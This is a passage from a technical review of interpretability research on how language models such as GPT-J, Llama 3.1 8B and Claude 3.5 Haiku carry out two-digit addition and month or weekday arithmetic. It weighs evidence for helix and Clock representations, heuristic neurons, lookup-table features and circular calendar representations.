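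Patching helix(*a* + *b*) at the last token cannot show whether the model adds by rotating a helix, because the patch replaces the whole answer. The model should then give the new sum whether it uses a Clock, column addition or a memorized table. The useful evidence would come from the stage where the model combines the two operands into one result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they do not know how the MLPs carry out this stage. They suspect that the MLPs use the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation. They add that even if models use the Clock, it may be one of several methods working together.

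A neuron could produce the products in these identities without any special design. If its activation function squares the sum of two cosines, for example, the result contains

$$2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$$

The first term on the right depends on the sum, as a Clock requires, but the second depends on the difference. Other neurons would have to cancel the second term to give a pure Clock. In a Pizza, the difference still affects the strength of the signal. The formula for the preactivations has no terms for *a* − *b*, so a good fit cannot show whether the model goes on to act as a Clock or a Pizza. It would help to repeat a test from the small networks and keep only one circle in GPT-J. Accuracy should then depend on *a* − *b* if the model uses a Pizza, but not if it uses a Clock.

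The periodic representation of the sum does rule out some rival explanations. A GPT-2-XL trained from scratch added with 94% accuracy without one, so finding one is informative. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested addition along a line by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations, adding pairs of points on it and checking which number was nearest to the result. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

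The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the 0.3% of the variance that the line leaves unexplained means a typical error of about 1.6 per number and 2.2 for a sum. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a sum lands within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time. GPT-J must therefore use something more precise than the line, but a table of last digits would provide that precision just as well as a Clock would.

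GPT-J's mistakes are equally hard to attribute to one method. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 46% are 10 too low and 28% are 10 too high. A forgotten carry could explain the answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They point instead to the logits, which peak every 10 numbers and tend to favour smaller answers. Any method that determines the last digit separately from the answer's size could produce this pattern.

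### Three models and one algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark found helix(*a* + *b*) in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as well as GPT-J, and called this compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. Because a lookup table or the Pizza algorithm could also produce that helix, the evidence supports a shared representation more than a shared algorithm. They analyzed heads, MLPs and neurons in detail only in GPT-J.

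The evidence is weakest for Llama, the best of the three models at addition. The helix for the operands works well in Llama, but patching helix(*a* + *b*) has less effect than in the other two models. In their appendix, Kantamneni and Tegmark say Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. This explanation is possible but not obvious, since the Clock's identities also require multiplying coordinates.

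Later work on Llama supports periodic representations of the sum but does not confirm the Clock. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identify neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that write Fourier features of the sum. They also say that earlier studies, including the one on the helix, had not shown how models use this geometry to compute. The exact shape is also unsettled, because Kumar and colleagues find stronger support for more elaborate shapes in the same three models. They regard these shapes as refinements of the helix.

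The experiments establish that two-digit addition in GPT-J depends on both the size and the periodic information in the operands, and that a similar representation of the sum appears at the last token and affects the answer. They also give good evidence that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 are mainly responsible for producing that representation. It is still unknown whether those MLPs rotate angles, look up combinations of digits or mix several methods.

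## Features that depend on the operands: heuristics and lookup tables

One way to study the MLPs that combine 36 and 59 is to record which problems make each neuron fire. Nikankin and colleagues did this in four open models, and researchers at Anthropic did something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both groups found features that respond to simple properties, such as a first number that ends in 6 or a sum near 92.

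People may mean three things when they say that such a feature depends on the input. Its activation can depend on the operands, as when a feature for "the first number ends in 6" is active on 36 + 59 but not on 35 + 59. Its effect can depend on the context. A feature for 4 + 5 should make the model write 9 after "4 + 5 =", but not after "(4 + 5) * 3 =". Finally, the explanation of the feature can depend on a prompt, if researchers traced its role on one problem and never checked others. A good explanation has to describe the first two, which are properties of the network, but the third is a gap in the evidence.

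### Operand plots

An operand plot shows how one feature responds to every problem in a set. The axes are the two operands, *a* and *b*, and the colour of each cell shows how active the feature is at "=" on that problem. With operands from 0 to 99, the plot has 10,000 cells. Features that follow different rules produce different shapes.

| The feature is active when | Shape on the plot | Active cells |
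|---|---|---|
| *a* ends in 6 | ten parallel stripes | 1,000 |
| *a* is near 36 and *b* is near 60 | one patch | depends on the precision |
| *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9 | a grid of separate points | 100 |
| the sum is between 88 and 97 | one diagonal band | 935 |
| the sum ends in 5 | twenty thin diagonals | 1,000 |

The problem 36 + 59 lies in all five shapes. Only 96 problems lie both in the diagonal band and on one of the thin diagonals, and each of them adds up to 95.

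For a fixed wording, an operand plot shows every case in which the feature is active. It doesn't show how that activity affects the answer, or how the network computed the property the feature responds to. For example, a neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 may compute the last digit or only read it from an earlier layer.

We can sometimes rule out that a neuron computed the property in one step. Suppose a neuron adds one contribution from *a* to one from *b* and fires if the total is above zero. It has the same limit as a logistic probe that reads the operands separately: if it fires for 36 + 59 and 31 + 54, it must also fire for 36 + 54 or 31 + 59, which both equal 90. So no such neuron can fire for every sum ending in 5 and for no others. It can fire exactly when *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, because swapping the second operands of two such problems gives two more such problems. A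 network of these neurons therefore needs an intermediate step between the operands and the last digit of the sum, and a table of digit pairs could provide it. The argument is not strict for Llama, because its gated neurons multiply two such totals of contributions from *a* and *b*.

### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with operands from 0 to 300. They report most of their results for Llama 3 8B. The faithfulness of its arithmetic circuit averages 0.96 and ranges from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. The circuit contains all the MLPs but only 20 attention heads for multiplication and 6 for each of the other operations.

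Three of these heads are used for all four operations. One copies the first operand to the position of "=", another copies the operator, and the third copies the second operand. When the researchers stopped earlier tokens from sending information to the operand and operator positions, the circuit worked as well as before, so each head carries information about only one token. The first MLP sorts the numbers into groups before the heads copy them. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another fires for numbers ending in 8.

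The answer appears at "=" from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers patched single neurons in those layers. The 200 most influential neurons in each layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 per operation, were enough for high faithfulness when all the others were held at their average activity. The researchers say that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operation, but the overlap they measured implies more sharing. On average, the sets for two operations have 54% of their combined members in common, so if the sets are equal in size, about 70% of the neurons in one also belong to the other.

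By looking at operand plots, the researchers identified five kinds of rule:

- Range. A neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158.
- Remainder. A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern. A neuron in layer 31 responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, and the numbers it promotes most include 164, 163 and 464.
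- Equal operands. In subtraction, a neuron of this kind raises the logit of 0.
- Several unrelated results. This kind occurs only in division.

Some neurons, which the researchers call direct heuristics, respond to both operands and directly raise the logits of answers that fit. Indirect heuristics respond to only one operand, which is not enough to determine an answer, and often write information for later layers to use.

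An algorithm then matched neurons with rules. For a rule that fit *k* problems, it took the *k* problems on which the neuron was most active and calculated the share that fit the rule. For direct heuristics, it first multiplied the activation by the neuron's effect on the logit of the right answer. A share of at least 0.6 counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

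A score of 0.6 means much more for a narrow rule than for a broad one. About half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no preference would score about 0.5 on that rule. A neuron would pass if 60% of the problems in its more active half had an even first operand. For a rule that fits 1% of problems, a neuron with no preference would score 0.01. Each neuron also has many chances to match, because the list contains 83 remainders for each operand and for the result, plus ranges and digit patterns. The researchers had no correct labels to compare with, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. The 91% is good evidence that most important neurons have a recognizable preference, but weaker evidence that a simple rule fully describes them.

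### Removing the heuristics

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. They compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that did not, all of which the model normally solves. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on the others. According to the researchers, accuracy on the fitting problems did not fall further because some neurons fail to fire on many problems that fit their rule, and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

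In a second test, they listed the heuristics that each problem's operands and answer should activate, then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of random neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The difference appeared in all four models and was clearest in the two Llamas. The labels therefore predict which neurons a model needs for a given problem, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

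But the ablations are little evidence of how those neurons get their information. If a model added with a Clock, later neurons would still have to read the sum from its circles and raise the matching logits, and removing the neurons for "ends in 5" would make the model worse at sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons in GPT-J's later layers that read the sum in this way. The heuristics about results are therefore compatible with a Clock, a Pizza or a lookup table in earlier layers. The heuristics about operands are more informative because they concern the inputs to the calculation, but many of them could also provide input to any of these three mechanisms.

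Nikankin and colleagues also tried to explain the model's mistakes by comparing 50 problems it solved with 50 it did not. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the explanation that too few heuristics applied to them. The neurons also raised the logit of the right answer slightly less on the failed problems. This only weakly supports the explanation that they did not raise it enough, because the model's choice also depends on the logits of competing answers, which this measure leaves out.

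To study how the mechanism developed, they used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from different points in training. They examined it from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At each earlier point, the neurons that would remain heuristic neurons to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all heuristic neurons contributed. Ablating the 25 best-matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate early method that heuristics later replaced. By contrast, the small network that learned the Clock first memorized its problems. But the finished Pythia solves only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions in this range, and a model that learns to add well may develop differently.

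### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, avoided this problem by building a replacement model. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of Claude's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then traced how the active features affect one another and the answer. They recorded this in an attribution graph, where the nodes are features and the connections are estimated effects. They removed weak nodes and connections, and grouped related features by hand.

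The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows two main paths. On one, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding such a number. That feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine the operands lookup-table features because they connect particular inputs with a stored result, like the table of one-digit sums many people memorise.

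The path that estimates the sum's size must use more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can total anything from 80 to 98, including both 85 and 95. To exclude 85, the network must represent that 36 and 59 are both in the upper half of their tens, or something equivalent. The size estimate must therefore include some of the information that school addition puts into the carry.

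Claude's explanation included carrying the 1, but that step does not appear in this graph. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 that Claude gave in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as in the short prompt. The evidence that the two paths exist is fairly good, but a carry step is harder to rule out because the graphs are incomplete.

Researchers at Anthropic also intervened on 36 + 59 by reversing the activity of groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit, left the path for size mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. The final 8 is what one would expect if the model now added 9 to itself. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, and adding 6 to itself would have given 92. The label "near 92" is also only approximate, because the model answered 98 even though 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92.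 These results support the separation of size from last digit better than they support the exact label on each feature.

### The same feature in other contexts

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no addition problem. In one table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature is active just before the end of a period that runs from minute 6 to minute 45. In a table of costs, it is active where the cost rises from 26,880 dollars to 35,820, an increase of about 9,000.

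The most surprising examples are academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in the simple addition problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

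This is the best evidence that the feature represents a step in a calculation. The researchers predicted a specific new last digit in a context that looks nothing like "36 + 59 =", and the model produced it. The citation experiment also showed that suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the output, but changed the prediction through the later features for the sum. Lindsey and colleagues say only that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 where the feature is active, so it is unclear how typical such cases are. They also leave open how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

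Claude completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects in this prompt. By default they push the model towards answering 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. An operand plot for "a + b =" could not show this second effect, because it covers only problems whose answer is the sum. This account of how the model reuses the sum is a hypothesis, since the graph is the only evidence for it.

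### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes to make up the difference on each prompt, so an important step in a graph may pass through a node that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed, so it can show what information attention moved but not why. The researchers report one case, in a task about opposites, where a crucial interaction works by changing where the model attends, so the method misses it.

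Each graph also covers a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 does not show whether 12 + 81 uses the same paths, or how often those paths fail. The operand plots help by showing which other problems activate each feature, but a feature can be active on a problem without causing its answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

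Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because these interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. Features after that layer can depart from the prediction, and so can the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as the most important check. The changes to 98 and to 1998 are checks of this stronger kind.

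Anthropic developed attribution graphs. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, Anthropic's researchers have worked with others from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind to replicate and extend that work.

### Similar features in Llama's neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces effects between the model's own neurons instead of using the replacement network, so there are no error nodes. It does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 additions with operands from 0 to 99. Each neuron gets an attribution score on each problem, which estimates how much it contributes to the output. To find neurons for sums ending in 5, the paper calculates how often a neuron scores higher on a random problem with such a sum than on a random problem without one. The result would be 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the property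 and 1 for a neuron that separates the two kinds of problem perfectly, or 0 if that neuron works against such answers.

For each of the ten last digits, the best neuron scored between 0.939 and 0.999. Because the search covered many neurons, some high scores might have arisen by chance, so the search was repeated with other divisors. For remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in base 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Besides the last-digit neurons, the search found little more than one neuron for odd sums and one related to divisibility by 5.

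This control helps interpret the list of remainders reported by Nikankin and colleagues, which also includes divisors such as 7, 11 and 13. They kept only divisors that at least one neuron matched. Their problems included multiplication and division, where such divisors might be useful, and they measured the neurons' activity rather than their contribution to the output. Some of the matches may also be due to the lenient threshold.

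The neurons for tens digits were noisier, and the paper suggests that they may estimate the size of the sum instead of computing the digit. That would fit the two paths in Claude. The paper also includes an automatically generated description of each neuron, based on ordinary text. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017, which suggests that the neuron also promotes a final 7 outside arithmetic.

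The replication covers only part of Anthropic's account. It searched for properties of the sum and did not look for neurons that combine a 6 with a 9. It also reports no experiment in which changing one of the addition neurons changed the answer. Its scores only estimate a neuron's effect, using gradients in a simplified version of the network. Claude and Llama appear to represent similar properties of the sum, but the evidence for lookup tables comes mainly from Claude.

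### When a set of rules amounts to an algorithm

Simple rules can add up to an exact procedure, although Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between memorization and an algorithm. Suppose a network has ten rules for the last digit of a sum and twenty for its size (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on up to 199). On each problem, one rule of each kind raises the logits of the answers it covers, and the right answer is the only one that both rules raise. These thirty rules can identify all 199 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and they can fire in any order.

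Combining the exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum also gives the correct answer, provided the estimate is off by less than 5. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate. The method has two variables, and a researcher can use it to predict what should happen after swapping either one. A network that passed those tests on many problems would carry out this algorithm in the sense of causal abstraction, even if each of its neurons followed a simple rule. School addition also relies on memorized digit sums, along with a carry and the same step repeated in every column.

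It is therefore useful to ask how well the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a true algorithm, but a network that used column addition could still make mistakes if its components were unreliable. The kinds of mistakes a model makes and its accuracy on larger numbers are more informative than its overall accuracy.

| | Column addition with an unreliable carry | Exact last digit with an unreliable size | Separate rules with gaps |
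|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mistakes | off by 10, depending on whether the units carry | off by 10, whether or not the units carry | of any size, where too few rules apply |
| Larger numbers | works if the same step repeats in each column | needs an ever more precise estimate | fails outside the ranges the rules cover |

Most of GPT-J's mistakes are off by exactly 10, with no clear link to carrying. Its mistakes fit the middle column best. A bag of heuristics could produce the same pattern if its rules for last digits were reliable and its rules for size were not. The word "bag" would then leave out the most important fact about the rules, which is that they divide the problem into two parts, the last digit and the size.

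GPT-J does badly on larger numbers. Nikankin and colleagues measured 23% accuracy on additions with operands up to 300, compared with 56% to 80% in the tests with operands up to about 100. Only about 11% of their problems have both operands below 100. If GPT-J solved those as often as in the other tests, it solved only 16% to 19% of the rest. Different prompts may explain part of the drop, but a drop this large suggests that GPT-J's method doesn't extend well beyond small numbers. But Llama 3 8B gets 97% of the same additions right, and Nikankin and colleagues describe both models as using a bag of heuristics, so the description alone isn't enough to predict how well a model generalizes.

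Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, set a much higher standard for claiming that a network follows an algorithm. They trained a transformer specifically to add multi-digit whole numbers, then verified the algorithm and the circuit that carries it out until it had no known failures, even in rare cases such as 99,999 + 1, where the carry passes through every column. Neither the study of Llama's heuristics nor that of Claude's features attempts such a proof, which would be far harder in a model trained on general text.

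A more practical test would be to check whether sums of different sizes share the same steps. If a model has one table of digit pairs, disabling its entry for 6 and 9 should disturb the last digit of all of 36 + 59, 346 + 129 and 1959 + 36. If it has separate rules for different ranges, some of these sums should be unaffected. Anthropic's experiments fit a shared table, because the feature for 6 and 9 matters in both the short problem and the citation, but this evidence covers only one entry out of a hundred, in two contexts.

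## A circle the model represents but does not add with: months and weekdays

Claude uses its feature for 6 and 9 both in short addition problems and in journal citations. The question "What month is six months after August?" also involves addition, but a model might answer it without using numbers. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, six months is half a turn, from August to February. This would be the Clock algorithm with a modulus of 12.

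Language models arrange months and weekdays in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, grouped the features with similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounts for. In GPT-2 Small they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and the months.

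### Moving the starting month around its circle

Engels and colleagues then tested larger models on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They took the highest-scoring month as the model's answer. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 questions right, and Mistral 7B got 125. On a similar task with weekdays, Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31.

The researchers tested whether the models use the circles by changing the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a circle within the five strongest principal components, moved the activation to the point for a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt with that different day or month. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B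 and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

This is good evidence that the models can read the starting month from the circle. It doesn't establish Engels and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, because their experiment changes an input to the addition. A model that turns August into 8 and then adds 6 could also read the month from the circle. Patching in a helix for one operand of 36 + 59 has the same limitation.

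The researchers also looked for a circle that represents the answer, but the strongest principal components at the last token did not show one. After they subtracted everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain separately, a clear circle for the answer appeared in layer 25 of Mistral 7B. They suggested that the late MLPs may compute the answer with a Clock or Pizza algorithm. Their evidence for this circle is a regression, so it shows how the model represents the answer but not how the model computes it.

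One result from the same paper shows that a model can represent weekdays and months as circles without being able to add with them. GPT-2 got 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about as many as guessing would give (7 and 12).

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such circles in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. The researchers prove that this regularity makes word-embedding models, which learn from such counts, arrange the months in a circle, and they find that the prediction also fits large language models. The circle persists even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. We should therefore expect a circle in a model trained on text, whatever method it uses to add.

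### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also argued that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

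To test whether the shifts matter, they then took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway along the circle towards the next or previous day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day mainly somewhere other than this circle.

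Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They caution that researchers don't yet fully understand what causes such plateaus. The result doesn't rule out rotation, since a Clock for weekdays only has to land on seven points. But it removes one reason to believe in rotation, and a model needs only seven separate states to look up a number for each day.

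### Where Llama combines the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They asked it to count forward by up to two full cycles and compared these tasks with ordinary addition of numbers from 1 to 100.

The model's mistakes were a first clue that it does not add by rotating around the circle. On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" are the same rotation. But if January is 1 and December is 12, only the second question has a sum above 12. Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. Larger offsets partly explain the drop, but the reported figures imply that even with offsets of at most 12, Llama missed about a third of the questions that pass December.

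This evidence is suggestive but depends on the set-up. Llama 3 8B, a slightly earlier model, made only one mistake on the month questions in the test by Engels and colleagues, even though more than half of those questions also go past December. That test used a different prompt and counted only the highest-scoring month as the answer.

Feucht and colleagues looked for where the model adds by using distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to behave like a variable of an algorithm. They searched at the last token after every attention and MLP step, separately for each task. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. The table gives the share of swaps that worked in layer 18.

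| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swaps of the starting month succeed about 80 percentage points less often immediately after the MLP in layer 18, so this MLP seems to combine the month and the offset into a result. In ordinary addition, the two operands are harder to separate even before the MLP, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

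If the model rotated the circle of months, the answer's position on that circle should appear at this point. The researchers trained circular probes using Engels and colleagues' method. They easily found the circle for the starting month at that month's token throughout the network, but could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

This failure alone is weak evidence against rotation. The probes used only the top five principal components, and in Mistral 7B the circle for the answer was also not visible in those components until the researchers subtracted the effects of the inputs. Patching between tasks gives a more direct test.

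### Patching sums into months and months into sums

If Llama turns August into 8 and adds 6, then "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" should both leave a representation of 14 after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt, within a subspace that combines the two answer subspaces found by alignment search.

The researchers first patched activations from addition prompts into months questions. With the activation from "6 + 8 =" patched into a question about any other month, the model should answer February. This worked about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary months questions with sums in the same range. For all three cyclic tasks, at least 40% of the patches gave the predicted answer. In the months and weekdays tasks, the patch did not make the model write the number, so later layers must have converted the sum into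 a month or weekday.

In the other direction, patching an activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds place when it counts months because counting months never requires it. The patch never made a month more likely.

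The most informative prompts have the same answer but different sums. Two months after January and fourteen months after January are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so a model that only rotated that circle could not represent them differently. After patching, the model gave different numbers on the addition prompt in such cases. The activation must therefore contain the sum before the model reduces it to a month.

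Some of the model's wrong answers also fit this account. On months questions the model got wrong, patching into addition still produced the right sum (30 for "twenty months after October," for example) in 63% of interventions. Llama often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month, which would explain why it has trouble with questions that pass December.

These patches are stronger evidence than the accuracies within each task because the researchers trained every subspace on a single task, so the training could not have created a match between months and numbers. Patching from months into addition shows that the sum is present in the months task, and patching from addition into months shows that later layers can turn a sum into a month.

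### The 28 neurons

The researchers next looked for the neurons that write the sum. Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream *h* and uses the result to scale its vector *d*:

$$m = \sum_i s_i d_i, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that brings strongly negative values close to zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged.

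Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's vector *d* lies in the answer subspace for addition:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|R^{\top} d_i\|}{\|d_i\|}$$

They kept the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. That is high, because a random vector would typically score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The 28 are about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same procedure selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

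They then measured accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero and, separately, with all the other neurons in that MLP set to zero. The cyclic tasks in this table use offsets of at most one cycle.

| Task | Unaltered | The 28 set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
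| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons clearly account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. They are not a complete circuit for addition, since every other layer was still working normally. Most of the new mistakes with only the 28 neurons came from problems with two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that help with larger sums. Months accuracy without the 28 is still well above guessing, so other neurons, or even a second method, may also contribute.

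Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy on two other wordings of each cyclic task. This makes it less likely that the neurons respond only to the format the researchers used to find them.

### How the vectors add up to an angle

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 group, for example, responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, and writes to the circle with that period. These periods suit decimal numbers, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24.

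Within a group, each neuron's vector points in a fixed direction on the circle, and the neuron's activity determines its length. Negative activity reverses it. Suppose the sum is 22 and the period is 5. The remainder is 2, so the right angle is 144°. An invented group of three neurons could produce it like this:

| Direction of the neuron's vector | Activity | What it adds (horizontal, vertical) |
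|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.81 | (−0.81, 0) |
| 120° | 0.91 | (−0.46, 0.79) |
| 240° | −0.10 | (0.05, 0.09) |

The three contributions add up to about (−1.21, 0.88), at 144°, although no single neuron points in that direction. In Llama, six neurons contribute to this sum for period 5. Feucht and colleagues plotted the vectors that the model's neurons actually write for four hours after 18:00, a problem whose sum is also 22. For periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the vectors added up to roughly the right angle. The neuron groups for periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

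The neurons' activities must depend on both inputs, which is possible because each neuron multiplies two readings together. In the hours task, one neuron's first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and its second responds to offsets that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two readings this way. In ordinary addition, all 28 mix the two operands in both readings.

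These products resemble the terms in the Clock's trigonometric identities, but a neuron that responds to one combination of remainders could also be an entry in a lookup table. The experiment therefore shows which neurons combine the inputs, but not which algorithm they use.

The group for period 2 has only two neurons, which push in opposite directions for odd and even sums. When the researchers removed both at the last token, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. For a sum of 14 (February), the neighbours are 13 (January) and 15 (March). The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The two neurons therefore help the model distinguish the answer from the numbers next to it.

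### What the circles of weekdays and months still do

These results undermine the inference that a model adds months by rotating a circle because it represents them on one. Llama 3.1 8B has the circle, but a good deal of evidence indicates that it adds with features for decimal numbers. Intervening on the starting month can't distinguish the two methods, because rotation and ordinary addition both depend on the starting month.

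The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the circles carry information that affects the output. At the start they carry the month or day in the question, and at the end they carry the answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the answer's circle in layer 28, and probability shifted smoothly from each weekday to the next. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days.

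The intervention in this experiment comes ten layers after the addition, so it concerns how the model expresses the answer. Gupta and colleagues add that the smooth change depends on intervening this late. On the same prompts, moving the starting day's activation around its circle in layer 2 produced step-like changes.

The circles that matter for the addition itself are the ones for decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone, then used them to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the angles for 6 should change the model's answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, steering did shift probability to the intended answers.

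However, the researchers had to place the activation ten times as far from the centre of each circle as it normally is, which no ordinary prompt would do. The success of steering also varied by prompt. It largely failed for "three months after January" but succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January". The researchers suggest that later layers may not rely on these features alone. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they use values from real prompts.

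### Gaps in the account

The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays. When they patched from weekdays into addition, the sums were 4 higher than expected if Monday is 1, as if the model counted Monday as 5. This numbering predicted the results in the other direction reasonably well. But steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The ablations are the strongest evidence that weekdays use the same neurons, because they don't depend on any numbering.

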